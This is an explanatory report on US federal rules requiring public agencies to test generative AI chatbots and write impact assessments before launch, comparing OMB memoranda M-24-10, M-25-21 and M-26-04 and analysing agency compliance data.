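# Pre-deployment testing requirements for generative AI used by public agencies in the United States

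## What agency chatbots are and which documents govern them

A public-facing chatbot answers members of the public in an agency's name. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text that can write fluent replies to questions nobody prepared it for. Federal, state and city agencies have all launched such chatbots. California opened Ask CA in September 2026 (Garcia, *California launches 'Ask CA' AI tool to help residents access government services*, 2026), and the federal government's America.gov followed on 29 September. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a site that uses Google's AI to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. The site only gives information for now, but it is due to start handling applications and renewals in 2027.

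Government chatbots as such are older. In February 2019 the federal site USA.gov put a bot named Sam on three of its pages. Staff had drawn a flowchart of all its responses and written the messages themselves, according to *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One person with a free afternoon could have read everything Sam was able to tell anyone. Nobody can do that with a language model, which composes each reply afresh, and so an agency has to learn by testing what it could once learn by reading. Federal policy draws a line in much the same place. The main memorandum on agency AI, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known by its number, M-25-21, leaves out of its definition of AI any system whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote. (OMB is the White House Office of Management and Budget.)

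### How the parts fit together

A hypothetical benefits-information chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions a year, or about 2,700 a day. Its users have lost their jobs, as some 20 million Americans do each year according to the magazine Governing. They ask whether they can get unemployment payments, what to do about groceries and health insurance, where to go and what to bring. The chatbot cannot approve or deny a claim. It could belong to a federal department, a state agency or a city office, and the documents that govern it depend largely on which.

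Suppose a woman asks an agency chatbot whether she qualifies for food assistance while her last paycheck is still on its way. The web page sends her question to software that searches an index of official pages for a few passages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. The software combines those passages with her question and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the agency that she never sees. These instructions might require the model to rely only on the supplied passages, avoid legal advice and reply in the language of the question. The vendor's model receives the combined text and writes a reply. A filter, often a smaller model, screens the incoming question or the outgoing reply. Google Cloud, for instance, sells a filter called Model Armor that screens for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, which is text meant to override the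 system's instructions. The page then displays the reply, usually with links.

Every one of these parts can work as its maker intended while the whole gives a bad answer. Retrieval may fetch last year's income limits, which the model then summarizes perfectly. An instruction to stay under 80 words may squeeze out the exception that applies to this particular woman. A filter that blocks talk of violence may stop someone from asking whether leaving an abusive husband changes her household for food assistance. The model alone, on a vendor's test bench, would have shown none of these faults, because the faults come from what the agency attached to it. (The attachments can also repair faults. A model that has the current rule in front of it does not need to remember it.)

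M-25-21 defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system and an "AI system" as the whole application or tool that runs on the model. The distinction matters more when several companies stand between the developer and the agency. Federal agencies commonly get their models through resellers, software integrators or platform operators, according to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025). These companies may add their own system prompts, filters or further training. An agency can therefore own a chatbot without knowing everything that shapes its answers, and a vendor's good test scores may come from testing something rather different from what residents will use.

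### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the correct deadline is 30 days, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.999 and "60" a probability of 0.001 when it reaches the number, about one in a thousand people who type the identical question will read the wrong deadline. Operators can reduce the randomness, but answers can still vary because people rarely type identical questions. Different wording, or an earlier remark in the same conversation, changes the text the model receives, which changes the probabilities.

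Agency chatbots also change while in use, as agencies edit their web pages, vendors update models, and someone rewrites the system prompt. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes an early example from America.gov. On its first day, the chatbot answered a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments that found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. A new instruction or filter seems more likely than chance, but two answers seen from outside cannot prove it. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the system tested on that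 date.

### The basic terms

A harmful output is an answer that would cause real loss if someone followed it: false legal or benefits advice, dangerous health advice, discrimination, or a leak of personal data. For example, it would be harmful for the benefits chatbot to tell a laid-off worker to wait until her severance pay runs out before filing for unemployment, if her state pays nothing for the weeks before a claim. A stilted sentence or a wrong date for the agency's founding does not count as a harmful output.

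The failure rate is the share of people's actual questions that get a harmful answer. At a rate of one in 1,000, the benefits chatbot would give 1,000 harmful answers a year, or nearly three a day. In this report, a harmful output is rare if its rate is below one in 1,000. Rare failures still matter, because a rate of one in 10,000 would mean harmful answers to 100 people a year.

Pre-deployment testing means running the system on questions or tasks before the public can use it, to see how well it works and how it fails. For example, staff might give a benefits chatbot 500 questions from the call center's log and have experienced caseworkers mark the answers. This doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. M-25-21 expressly allows agencies to test by querying the service and observing its outputs when they lack the code, the model or the data.

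Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system produce harmful or forbidden output. The 500 ordinary questions test ordinary use, whereas a red-teamer might pose as a claimant's landlord and try to get the claimant's personal details. In 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10, defined red-teaming only by pointing to an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The definitions in M-25-21 omit the term.

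An AI impact assessment is a written record of a system's purpose, data, expected benefits, likely harms and safeguards, signed by the official who accepts the risk. For the benefits chatbot, it might record that the agency hopes to shorten telephone queues, that a wrong deadline could cause a family to lose a month of food assistance, that every answer will link to the official rule, and that the deputy director has accepted the remaining risk.

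A system card is written by the developer rather than the agency, and describes a model or product, its known risks and its evaluation results. The card for the model inside the benefits chatbot might report accuracy on a standard set of questions in English and Spanish. It would probably not cover one state's filing deadlines, since the developer had no reason to test them. In M-26-04, OMB lists model cards and data cards alongside system cards and notes that few vendors produce all three.

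### What changes when the speaker is a government

A person who needs unemployment payments has only one office to turn to for official help, even if it answers mainly through a chatbot she distrusts, whereas a shopper can go to another store. The administration wants America.gov to become the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026).

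People also have good reason to take the answers as official. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the site's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources," but the site also advises visitors to double-check important information. M-24-10 used the term "automation bias" for the tendency at work here, which is to favor what an automated system suggests and fail to look for evidence against it.

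The British government's designers faced the same difficulty with GOV.UK Chat. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes hallucination as a response that presents incorrect information as fact, and it describes a "check this answer" feature that links to official guidance. The links help users who open them, but they are less helpful to people who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't follow the official guidance.

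The person who believes a wrong answer usually bears the consequences. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability annuity. Staff gave him an outdated rule, and he relied on it and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the bad advice did not entitle him to money the statute denied him. Someone who relied on a federal chatbot's wrong advice would probably fare no better. M-25-21 would not help either, because by its own terms it governs agencies' use of AI and creates no rights for the public.

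### Kinds of instrument and whom they bind

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can bind agencies, companies or private individuals. The federal rules on agency chatbots stem from two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 essentially repeated that order because OMB had not yet produced the guidance.

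An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Governors issue similar orders to state agencies.

An OMB memorandum turns these broad commands into instructions an agency can carry out. OMB is the office that carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the federal government, and its memoranda on AI bind federal agencies. They do not bind states, cities or companies. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call them "intermediate instruments". The memoranda have to be specific enough for OMB to check compliance, yet general enough to cover software that detects invasive bullfrogs, software that assesses suicide risk among veterans, and service chatbots. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so the account is partly an insider's,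 but the practical force is plain from the text: an agency whose covered AI does not meet the minimum practices must stop using it. (Those practices include testing and an impact assessment.)

These requirements apply to agencies and bind vendors only through contracts. Under M-26-04, for example, agencies must write the memorandum's requirements into new solicitations and orders for language models, and should mark the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach then risks losing the contract.

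States and cities set their own rules. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists California, Kentucky, Texas, Vermont and Virginia among the states that have regulated their governments' use of AI through legislation or executive action, and suggests that they could use the federal memoranda as blueprints. A city policy usually comes from the mayor's office or the technology department. It binds the city's own departments and staff, and applies to vendors only through their contracts with the city.

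### The federal documents in order

| Date | Document | Purpose | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies | In force |
| Late 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Told OMB to write minimum practices for AI affecting rights or safety | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 28 March 2024 | M-24-10 | Minimum practices for agency use of AI | M-25-21 replaced it |
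| 24 September 2024 | M-24-18 | Rules for buying AI | M-25-22 replaced it |
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 | Current minimum practices for agency use of AI | In force |
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-22 | Current rules for buying AI | In force |
| 11 December 2025 | M-26-04 | Contract terms and vendor information for language models | In force |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that revoking Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it, so M-24-10 remained in effect. Executive Order 14179, issued on 23 January, began a review of the inherited policies. OMB replaced the memorandum in April. It had little choice but to issue a replacement, because the 2020 statute still required some guidance. Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change between the two versions.

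M-26-04 has a different basis, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no later memorandum with AI in its title. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while M-25-21 has no expiry date.

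## Deciding whether the federal testing rules apply

Under M-25-21, a federal agency must test a chatbot and write an impact assessment before launch only if the chatbot counts as high-impact AI. The agency that wants to launch the chatbot decides whether it counts. Two agencies could therefore use the same product in much the same way, with only one required to test it and write the assessment.

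### What the memorandum leaves out

M-25-21 applies to nearly every federal body, including independent regulators. OMB took its definition of "agency" from a statute that excludes the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate. The memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices. It also excludes basic and applied research (unless the research is meant to produce an application for agency use), work on general standards for measuring AI, and an agency's examination of a company's AI because that company is an enforcement target.

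These exclusions are little help to a department that wants to put a chatbot on its website. Buying the chatbot doesn't exempt it, since the memorandum covers AI that others develop or acquire on an agency's behalf. A simple chatbot isn't exempt either, because OMB wrote that a system can count as AI no matter how technically simple it is.

### The "principal basis" test

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" of sufficient consequence. The effect may be legal, binding, material or simply significant, and it must fall on at least one of six things:

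- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive government information

A chatbot that discusses food assistance or disability payments clearly meets the second half of this test, because the effect on someone who needs the money is significant. The disputed part is "principal basis", which OMB did not define. OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can presumably have more than one. For example, a caseworker might rely equally on a doctor's letter and an AI summary of the claimant's file. OMB expressly says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so putting a person in charge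 of the decision does not by itself exempt it.

In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the test "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memorandum, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her criticism also applies to the earlier rules in M-24-10, which used the same phrase.

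### The presumed categories

OMB also lists 15 purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact. Three matter most for chatbots. The first covers the ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits, along with decisions on those requests and on continued eligibility. The second covers medical functions, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. This would include a veterans' hospital chatbot that tells a patient how soon his chest pain needs attention, but not one that only gives parking directions. The third covers translation where the responses are legally binding, or where the conversation directly informs an agency decision or action.

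The combination of a definition and a list dates from M-24-10. During the drafting, some commenters asked for a complete list of risky uses, and others asked for graded tiers of risk like the European Union's. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) rejected both. OMB argued that federal missions were too varied for any list to be complete and that the risk of a use depended too heavily on its context.

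M-24-10 classed AI as rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a significant effect on that party's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It classed AI as safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The 2025 memorandum merged the two categories. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the single category as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence".

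| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Test in the definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action | The same |
| What triggers the presumption | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity | AI is a principal basis for an agency decision or action in a listed category |
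| Who can rule a listed use out | Only the chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What that person must write | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB hears of it | Within 30 days | On request |

OMB's lists of presumed uses changed their standard from "control or significantly influence" to "the principal basis", while its definitions have said "a principal basis" throughout. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes this as a change in the standard, which is accurate only for the lists. The old presumption covered many uses that might not meet the definition, and when one didn't, a senior official had to explain why. Read literally, the new presumption applies only after an agency has found a principal basis, which already nearly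 satisfies the definition.

OMB also dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from its lists, according to an earlier Brookings comparison. But the new list is stricter about live interpretation. M-24-10 presumed it to be rights-impacting only when no competent human interpreter was present, and M-25-21 has no such exception.

### Recording the decision

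If an official concludes that a chatbot falls within a listed category but isn't high-impact, the official must put that conclusion in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, a post every agency must fill. The chief AI officer tracks these determinations and can reverse them at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, as far as the law allows.

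M-25-21 is less clear about how OMB learns of the determination. Under the body of the memo, chief AI officers supply determinations on request, but under the table of deadlines at the end, agencies must report them directly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives detailed instructions for reporting waivers but none for reporting determinations. In practice, the public record is usually a single field in the agency's yearly inventory of AI uses, where one permitted answer is that a use is presumed high-impact but is not.

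A chatbot that fits none of the 15 categories does not need this written determination. The agency still has to check the chatbot against the definition, because OMB says the list is not exhaustive.

### Four hypothetical cases

**A bot that gives office hours.** The department can enter this bot in its inventory and launch it, because the department bases no decisions on the bot's answers and opening hours are in none of the presumed categories. A wrong answer could still hurt someone, such as a man who has until Friday to appeal and is told, falsely, that the office is open that day. Keeping the bot to office hours is harder than launching it, because some visitors will ask whether they qualify for disability payments, and a language model can give an opinion on that too. OMB tells agencies to evaluate the AI's specific output, so the department should classify the bot by what it actually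 answers. Widening the bot's scope later may be a "significant modification", OMB's term for a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading.

Suppose a federal department owns the benefits-information chatbot, which decides no claims. The department will probably say that its caseworkers never see the chatbot's answers and decide each claim on the application and the evidence. By that reasoning, no output is a principal basis for any agency decision, so the testing and impact assessment are optional.

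**An agent that fills in the application.** An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks as well as writing replies. This one interviews the claimant, fills in the form and submits it, so it bears very directly on her "ability to apply". If it records three people in a household of four, the department will calculate the payment for three. The department might argue that the claimant checked and signed the form, so her statement is the principal basis for the decision and the agent only typed it. That reading of the memorandum seems weak to me, given what OMB wrote about human oversight.

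 The safer course is to treat the agent as high-impact, and America.gov will face the same question when it starts handling applications in 2027.

Whether OMB presumes a translation tool to be high-impact depends on what the tool is used to translate. Translating a page of opening hours into Vietnamese does not trigger the presumption. Translating a claimant's replies during an eligibility interview does, even with a human interpreter in the room, because the conversation directly informs an agency decision. A department that uses one tool for both jobs has to classify each use separately.

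### Whose decision counts

The benefits-information chatbot is the difficult case, because people act on its answers even though the department does not. A woman waiting for her last paycheck might ask about food assistance, be wrongly told that she earns too much, and never apply. The chatbot's answer would not be the basis of a department decision, because the department would not have made one. She would still lose the same benefits as someone wrongly denied, and she would have no denial to appeal.

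The narrow reading has good support in the text. OMB introduces the presumed categories with the words "agency decision or action", and a footnote on the "principal basis" test also refers to agency action. The memorandum as a whole governs how agencies use AI. If every private choice counted, an AI search box on almost any federal website might become high-impact, because people rely on weather forecasts and travel warnings to make serious choices.

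The definition can be read more broadly because it refers to "decisions or actions" without saying whose. The chatbot's answer was the principal basis for the woman's decision not to apply, and that decision has a material effect on her access to a critical government service. OMB also lists the "ability to apply" separately from the adjudication of requests, and a person can in practice lose that ability before a caseworker is involved. OMB's section on risk includes risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision and from cases where nobody can readily see that a decision took place. However, that section explains what risks are and does not broaden the definition of high-impact AI.

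Another version of the argument avoids the difficulty with the word "agency". When a department answers a resident's question in its own name, the answer is an action by the department, and it consists entirely of the AI's output. Such advice isn't binding, but OMB's definition also covers effects that are merely "significant". In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a retired welder lost six months of payments after relying on incorrect official advice that did not bind the government, and a loss like that would seem to qualify.

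Most agencies would probably adopt the narrow reading, and the text gives them reasonable grounds to do so. Hiring and pre-employment screening are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, yet Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that supports the evaluation of applicants unlikely to be high-impact. If so, an agency could argue even more easily that a chatbot that only gives information is not high-impact. A chief AI officer can still choose the broader reading, which much better reflects the likely harm from a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for benefits.

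### Pilots

A high-impact chatbot can go before the public without the minimum practices if it is a pilot. Four conditions apply:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. Where possible, people can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

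M-24-10 had no equivalent. It exempted AI under controlled testing and encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing before a wider release. OMB gives no figure for "limited", so agencies have considerable discretion in interpreting it. If the benefits chatbot served 5 percent of its usual traffic for 90 days, it would answer about 12,000 questions. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, about 12 people would get a harmful answer during a pilot that most officials would call small.

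### Waivers and the duty to stop

With a waiver, unlike a determination, the agency accepts that the system is high-impact but excuses it from one or more of the minimum practices. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after a written assessment of the specific system and its context. The assessment must find that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and reconsider it if conditions change significantly. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver. Where the use is secret, they publish only the number of uses with waivers and the number of requirements waived for each.

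OMB included the yearly recertification and the public summaries in M-24-10 in response to commenters who said in late 2023 that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. Agencies can be stricter than OMB requires. The National Archives, for example, grants waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for uses the directive prohibits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A department's own directive presumably cannot relax OMB's conditions for waiving a minimum practice, but it can remove protections the department had added.

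If a high-impact use has no waiver, is not a pilot and fails to meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue the AI functionality. For the benefits site, this means switching off the chatbot but keeping the ordinary pages and the telephone line. The deadline for existing systems was 3 April 2026. In 2024, some commenters wanted OMB to enforce compliance through agencies' budgets, but OMB declined to commit to this in advance.

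### What agencies have reported

The best public evidence is the inventory OMB compiled from agencies' reports for 2025. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file, counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 uses, though presumed high-impact, were not. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Justice Department and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services lists 447 uses and calls two of them high-impact, which seems low given its mission.

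The Social Security Administration reports 33 AI uses, nine of them high-impact, while Brookings counts 17 that support service delivery or benefits processing. At least eight of those 17 are therefore not labeled high-impact and fall outside the mandatory practices. That isn't necessarily wrong, since some of them may only sort mail or schedule appointments.

The share of uses subject to mandatory practices fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025, though their number rose from 351 to 445. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Among the matched uses that had been rights- or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. For over half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses became high-impact after not having been rights- or safety-impacting. At least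 among the matched uses, the new test has therefore exempted fewer existing systems than its critics might have expected.

Agencies do not classify AI uses as high-impact consistently. Brookings found that, within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided uses were not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classified similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Two offices of the Justice Department gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

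Compliance at the deadline was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes inquiries to 28 agencies. The VA had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update.

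Reclassification may be an honest correction, and an office assistant such as Copilot does seem an odd fit for the high-impact category. But reclassifying a system takes an agency much less effort than testing it, and outsiders can rarely tell from a line in a spreadsheet whether the agency was correcting an error or avoiding the tests.

According to AI Analytics, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses, testing in progress for 82, and nothing for 318. Many of the blanks are allowed, because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed uses. Brookings' figure is more informative because it covers only deployed high-impact uses, over 85 percent of which lacked some required information about risk. Brookings counts "in progress" as missing, which seems fair for a system already in use, but its figure may not reflect the VA's April update. Both figures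 rely on agencies' descriptions of their own work, and a "yes" in the testing field doesn't show how much testing staff did.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool. The department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

Independent checks are rarer than self-reports. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal 2022, well before M-25-21. More recently, the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026, its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications for such uses, a governance board, and a strategy for generative AI (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step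 up its AI game*).

Anyone looking for these records now needs to search for "super intelligence" as well as "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the old term with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so the test for high-impact AI is the same as before. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* already uses the new term and still cites M-25-21 as the basis for its compliance plan.

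## The testing and impact assessment that federal rules require

A federal agency that classes a chatbot as high-impact must test it and write an impact assessment before the public can use it. OMB set out both duties in section 4(b) of M-25-21. The testing requirement is two sentences long and lets the agency decide how many questions to ask, who marks the answers and what score is good enough.

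### What the testing clause asks for

Agencies must "develop pre-deployment testing and prepare risk mitigation plans". These must reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and identify expected benefits. A risk mitigation plan sets out what the agency will do about failures. The benefits chatbot's plan might be to display the official text of every filing deadline so that the model never has to paraphrase one.

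OMB did not define "expected real-world outcomes", but the natural reading is that agencies should judge answers by what happens to the people who read them. Suppose a laid-off worker asks when to file for unemployment, in a state that pays nothing for the weeks before a claim. The chatbot replies only with an accurate list of the documents she will need. She might spend two weeks collecting them before filing and lose two weeks of payments. A tester who only compared the reply with official pages would miss this problem, because every sentence in the reply is true. The tester would also need to consider what the worker would do next.

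A weaker reading is also possible, in which the words about outcomes describe only the mitigation plans. An agency could then run a vendor's standard set of questions and separately write down how it expects the public to be affected. That might well comply, but the agency would learn little about its own chatbot.

An agency that cannot see the model, its code or its data must still test the chatbot, for example by querying it or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

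Querying suits a chatbot well because staff can type the questions that residents would type and get replies through the same retrieval, system prompt and filter. The test can therefore expose an outdated page as easily as a weak model. However, staff cannot tell from an answer alone why it is wrong. If the chatbot gives the wrong income limit, for example, they would need a log of the retrieved passages to tell whether retrieval fetched an old page or the model misread a current one.

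Sending the questions to the vendor is riskier because the vendor could train its system on them, and the system could then look accurate in tests but do worse in real use. Elsewhere in M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to make sure, where practicable, that vendors do not train their systems on the test data. An agency could send the vendor half of its questions and keep the other half for its own staff to ask just before launch.

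The agency also has to query the right version of the chatbot, since a vendor may offer a demonstration version without the agency's pages or instructions. OMB's M-24-10 required tests of the AI "as well as components that rely on it". The 2025 clause in M-25-21 omits those words, but the memo as a whole applies to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", which is a good argument for testing the assembled chatbot.

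### What goes into the impact assessment

OMB requires seven parts:

1. the purpose and expected benefit, with metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the agency's existing process
2. the quality of the data and the model's capability, with a summary of the data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation, and of any information in it about legally protected classes
3. the potential impacts of using or not using the AI, including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned remedies
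4. a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after significant modifications
5. direct costs and expected savings
6. the results of an independent review
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The most likely harm from a benefits chatbot is wrong advice, which the part on impacts does not mention. None of the seven parts would stop an agency from writing at length about leaks and discrimination and leaving out wrong advice. That would be a poor reading of "potential impacts", especially because OMB's own list of what creates AI risk begins with inaccurate or misleading outputs.

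Asking about the impact of *not* using AI seems fair, because a person who hangs up after 40 minutes on hold may miss a deadline too. But an agency can make that argument for almost any chatbot, and the argument is weak unless the agency has measured how well its telephone line works.

None of the impact assessment's seven parts expressly requires the test results. OMB asks for a summary of the data used in testing, and an agency might satisfy this by describing the test questions without giving the score. An agency could reasonably include the score under "model capability", and most officials would presumably want to see it before signing.

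Agencies must also update the assessment periodically, using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". In statistics, a target variable is the quantity a model predicts, such as whether a borrower will default. The term fits a chatbot awkwardly because a language model predicts the next piece of text. A sensible substitute for the benefits chatbot would be the share of users who then file on time.

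### The reviewer and the signature

The independent reviewer works inside the agency and must not have been involved in development. The reviewer could still report to the same deputy secretary as the development team. The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps in the assessment but cannot block the launch. The agency must include any comments in the file and share them with the official who accepts the risk.

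The process therefore depends mostly on the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. For the benefits chatbot, that could be the program manager who proposed it. She knows the service and will have to answer for its failures, but she also has the most to gain from launching on schedule. As a safeguard, OMB requires that she have the reviewer's comments when she decides. If the chatbot later causes people to lose their benefits, an inspector general can at least find out what each official knew.

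### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-24-10 had one set of duties for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and another for rights-impacting AI only. A benefits chatbot covered by the rules would most likely have been rights-impacting, so the table includes both sets.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing conditions | Should mirror deployment "as closely as possible" | Testing and plans reflect "expected real-world outcomes" | Shortened |
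| Testing without access to the model | Query the service or send the vendor test data | The same | Kept |
| Benefits against risks | Agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Agency describes benefits and impacts, and must stop if "proper risk mitigation is not possible" | Weakened |
| Independent evaluation | Reviewer examines the impact assessment and the test results | Reviewer examines the impact assessment | Shortened |
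| Disparities between groups | Agency tests for significant differences in performance and mitigates harmful ones | Agency describes data on protected classes and plans against unlawful discrimination | Separate test dropped |
| Public notice | Agency tells people who use the service about the AI | No such duty among the minimum practices | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for full launches |
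| Public input | Agency consults affected communities | Agency offers a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Shortened |
| Cost analysis | Not a required part | Direct costs and expected savings | Added |
| Signature accepting the risk | Not a required part | Required | Added |

The old rules were less strict than they appear in a table. OMB wrote that test conditions "should" mirror deployment and that agencies "should not" use AI whose benefits did not outweigh its risks. The strictest wording was in the paragraph on independent evaluation, which said agencies "must" review the documents to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under the 2025 rules, the reviewer only has to look for concerns and gaps in the assessment.

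Dropping the disparity test could hide a serious fault. Suppose staff ask the benefits chatbot 900 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, and find two harmful answers in English and three in Spanish. The overall rate is 0.5 percent, but the rate in Spanish is 3 percent, more than ten times the rate in English. Staff will miss this difference unless they count the two groups separately. M-25-21 still requires an agency to plan against unlawful discrimination and watch for it after launch, but does not expressly require it to compare the groups before launch.

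M-24-10 required the opt-out to be "prominent, readily available, and accessible", so for a chatbot, a telephone number three pages deep in the agency's website would not have been enough. A chief AI officer could waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship.

### Why OMB shortened the list

OMB explained its approach in general terms, without defending each deletion. It wanted "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, and requirements that agencies could understand and carry out. It also told agencies to keep their practices proportionate to the expected risk. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The tone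 also changed for chief AI officers, who oversee compliance with the minimum practices. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, calls them "change agents and AI advocates".

The case for a shorter list is reasonable. An overworked office may fill in 20 boxes badly when it could have filled in seven well, and the public gets no benefit from a chatbot that never launches. Experience provides little evidence either way, because the 2024 practices became mandatory on 1 December 2024 and OMB replaced them four months later.

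The critics FedScoop interviewed around the April 2026 deadline were more worried about compliance than about the shorter text. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that without these practices "some of the riskiest tools" would escape real oversight. He found agencies' continued trouble harder to excuse because, he said, the Trump administration had kept many of the earlier practices and agencies had been working on them since March 2024.

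A case from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) supports the critics. According to U.S. Medicine, the department's inspector general found that the VA had not acknowledged how much clinicians were using AI chat tools in patient care. The VA had classified the tools as minimal-risk, but the inspector general argued that clinical use made them high-impact. VA leaders had told Congress that they meant to "aggressively deploy" AI. The error was mainly one of classification, which the longer 2024 list would not have prevented. But the case shows how easily an agency told to hurry can skip the tests altogether.

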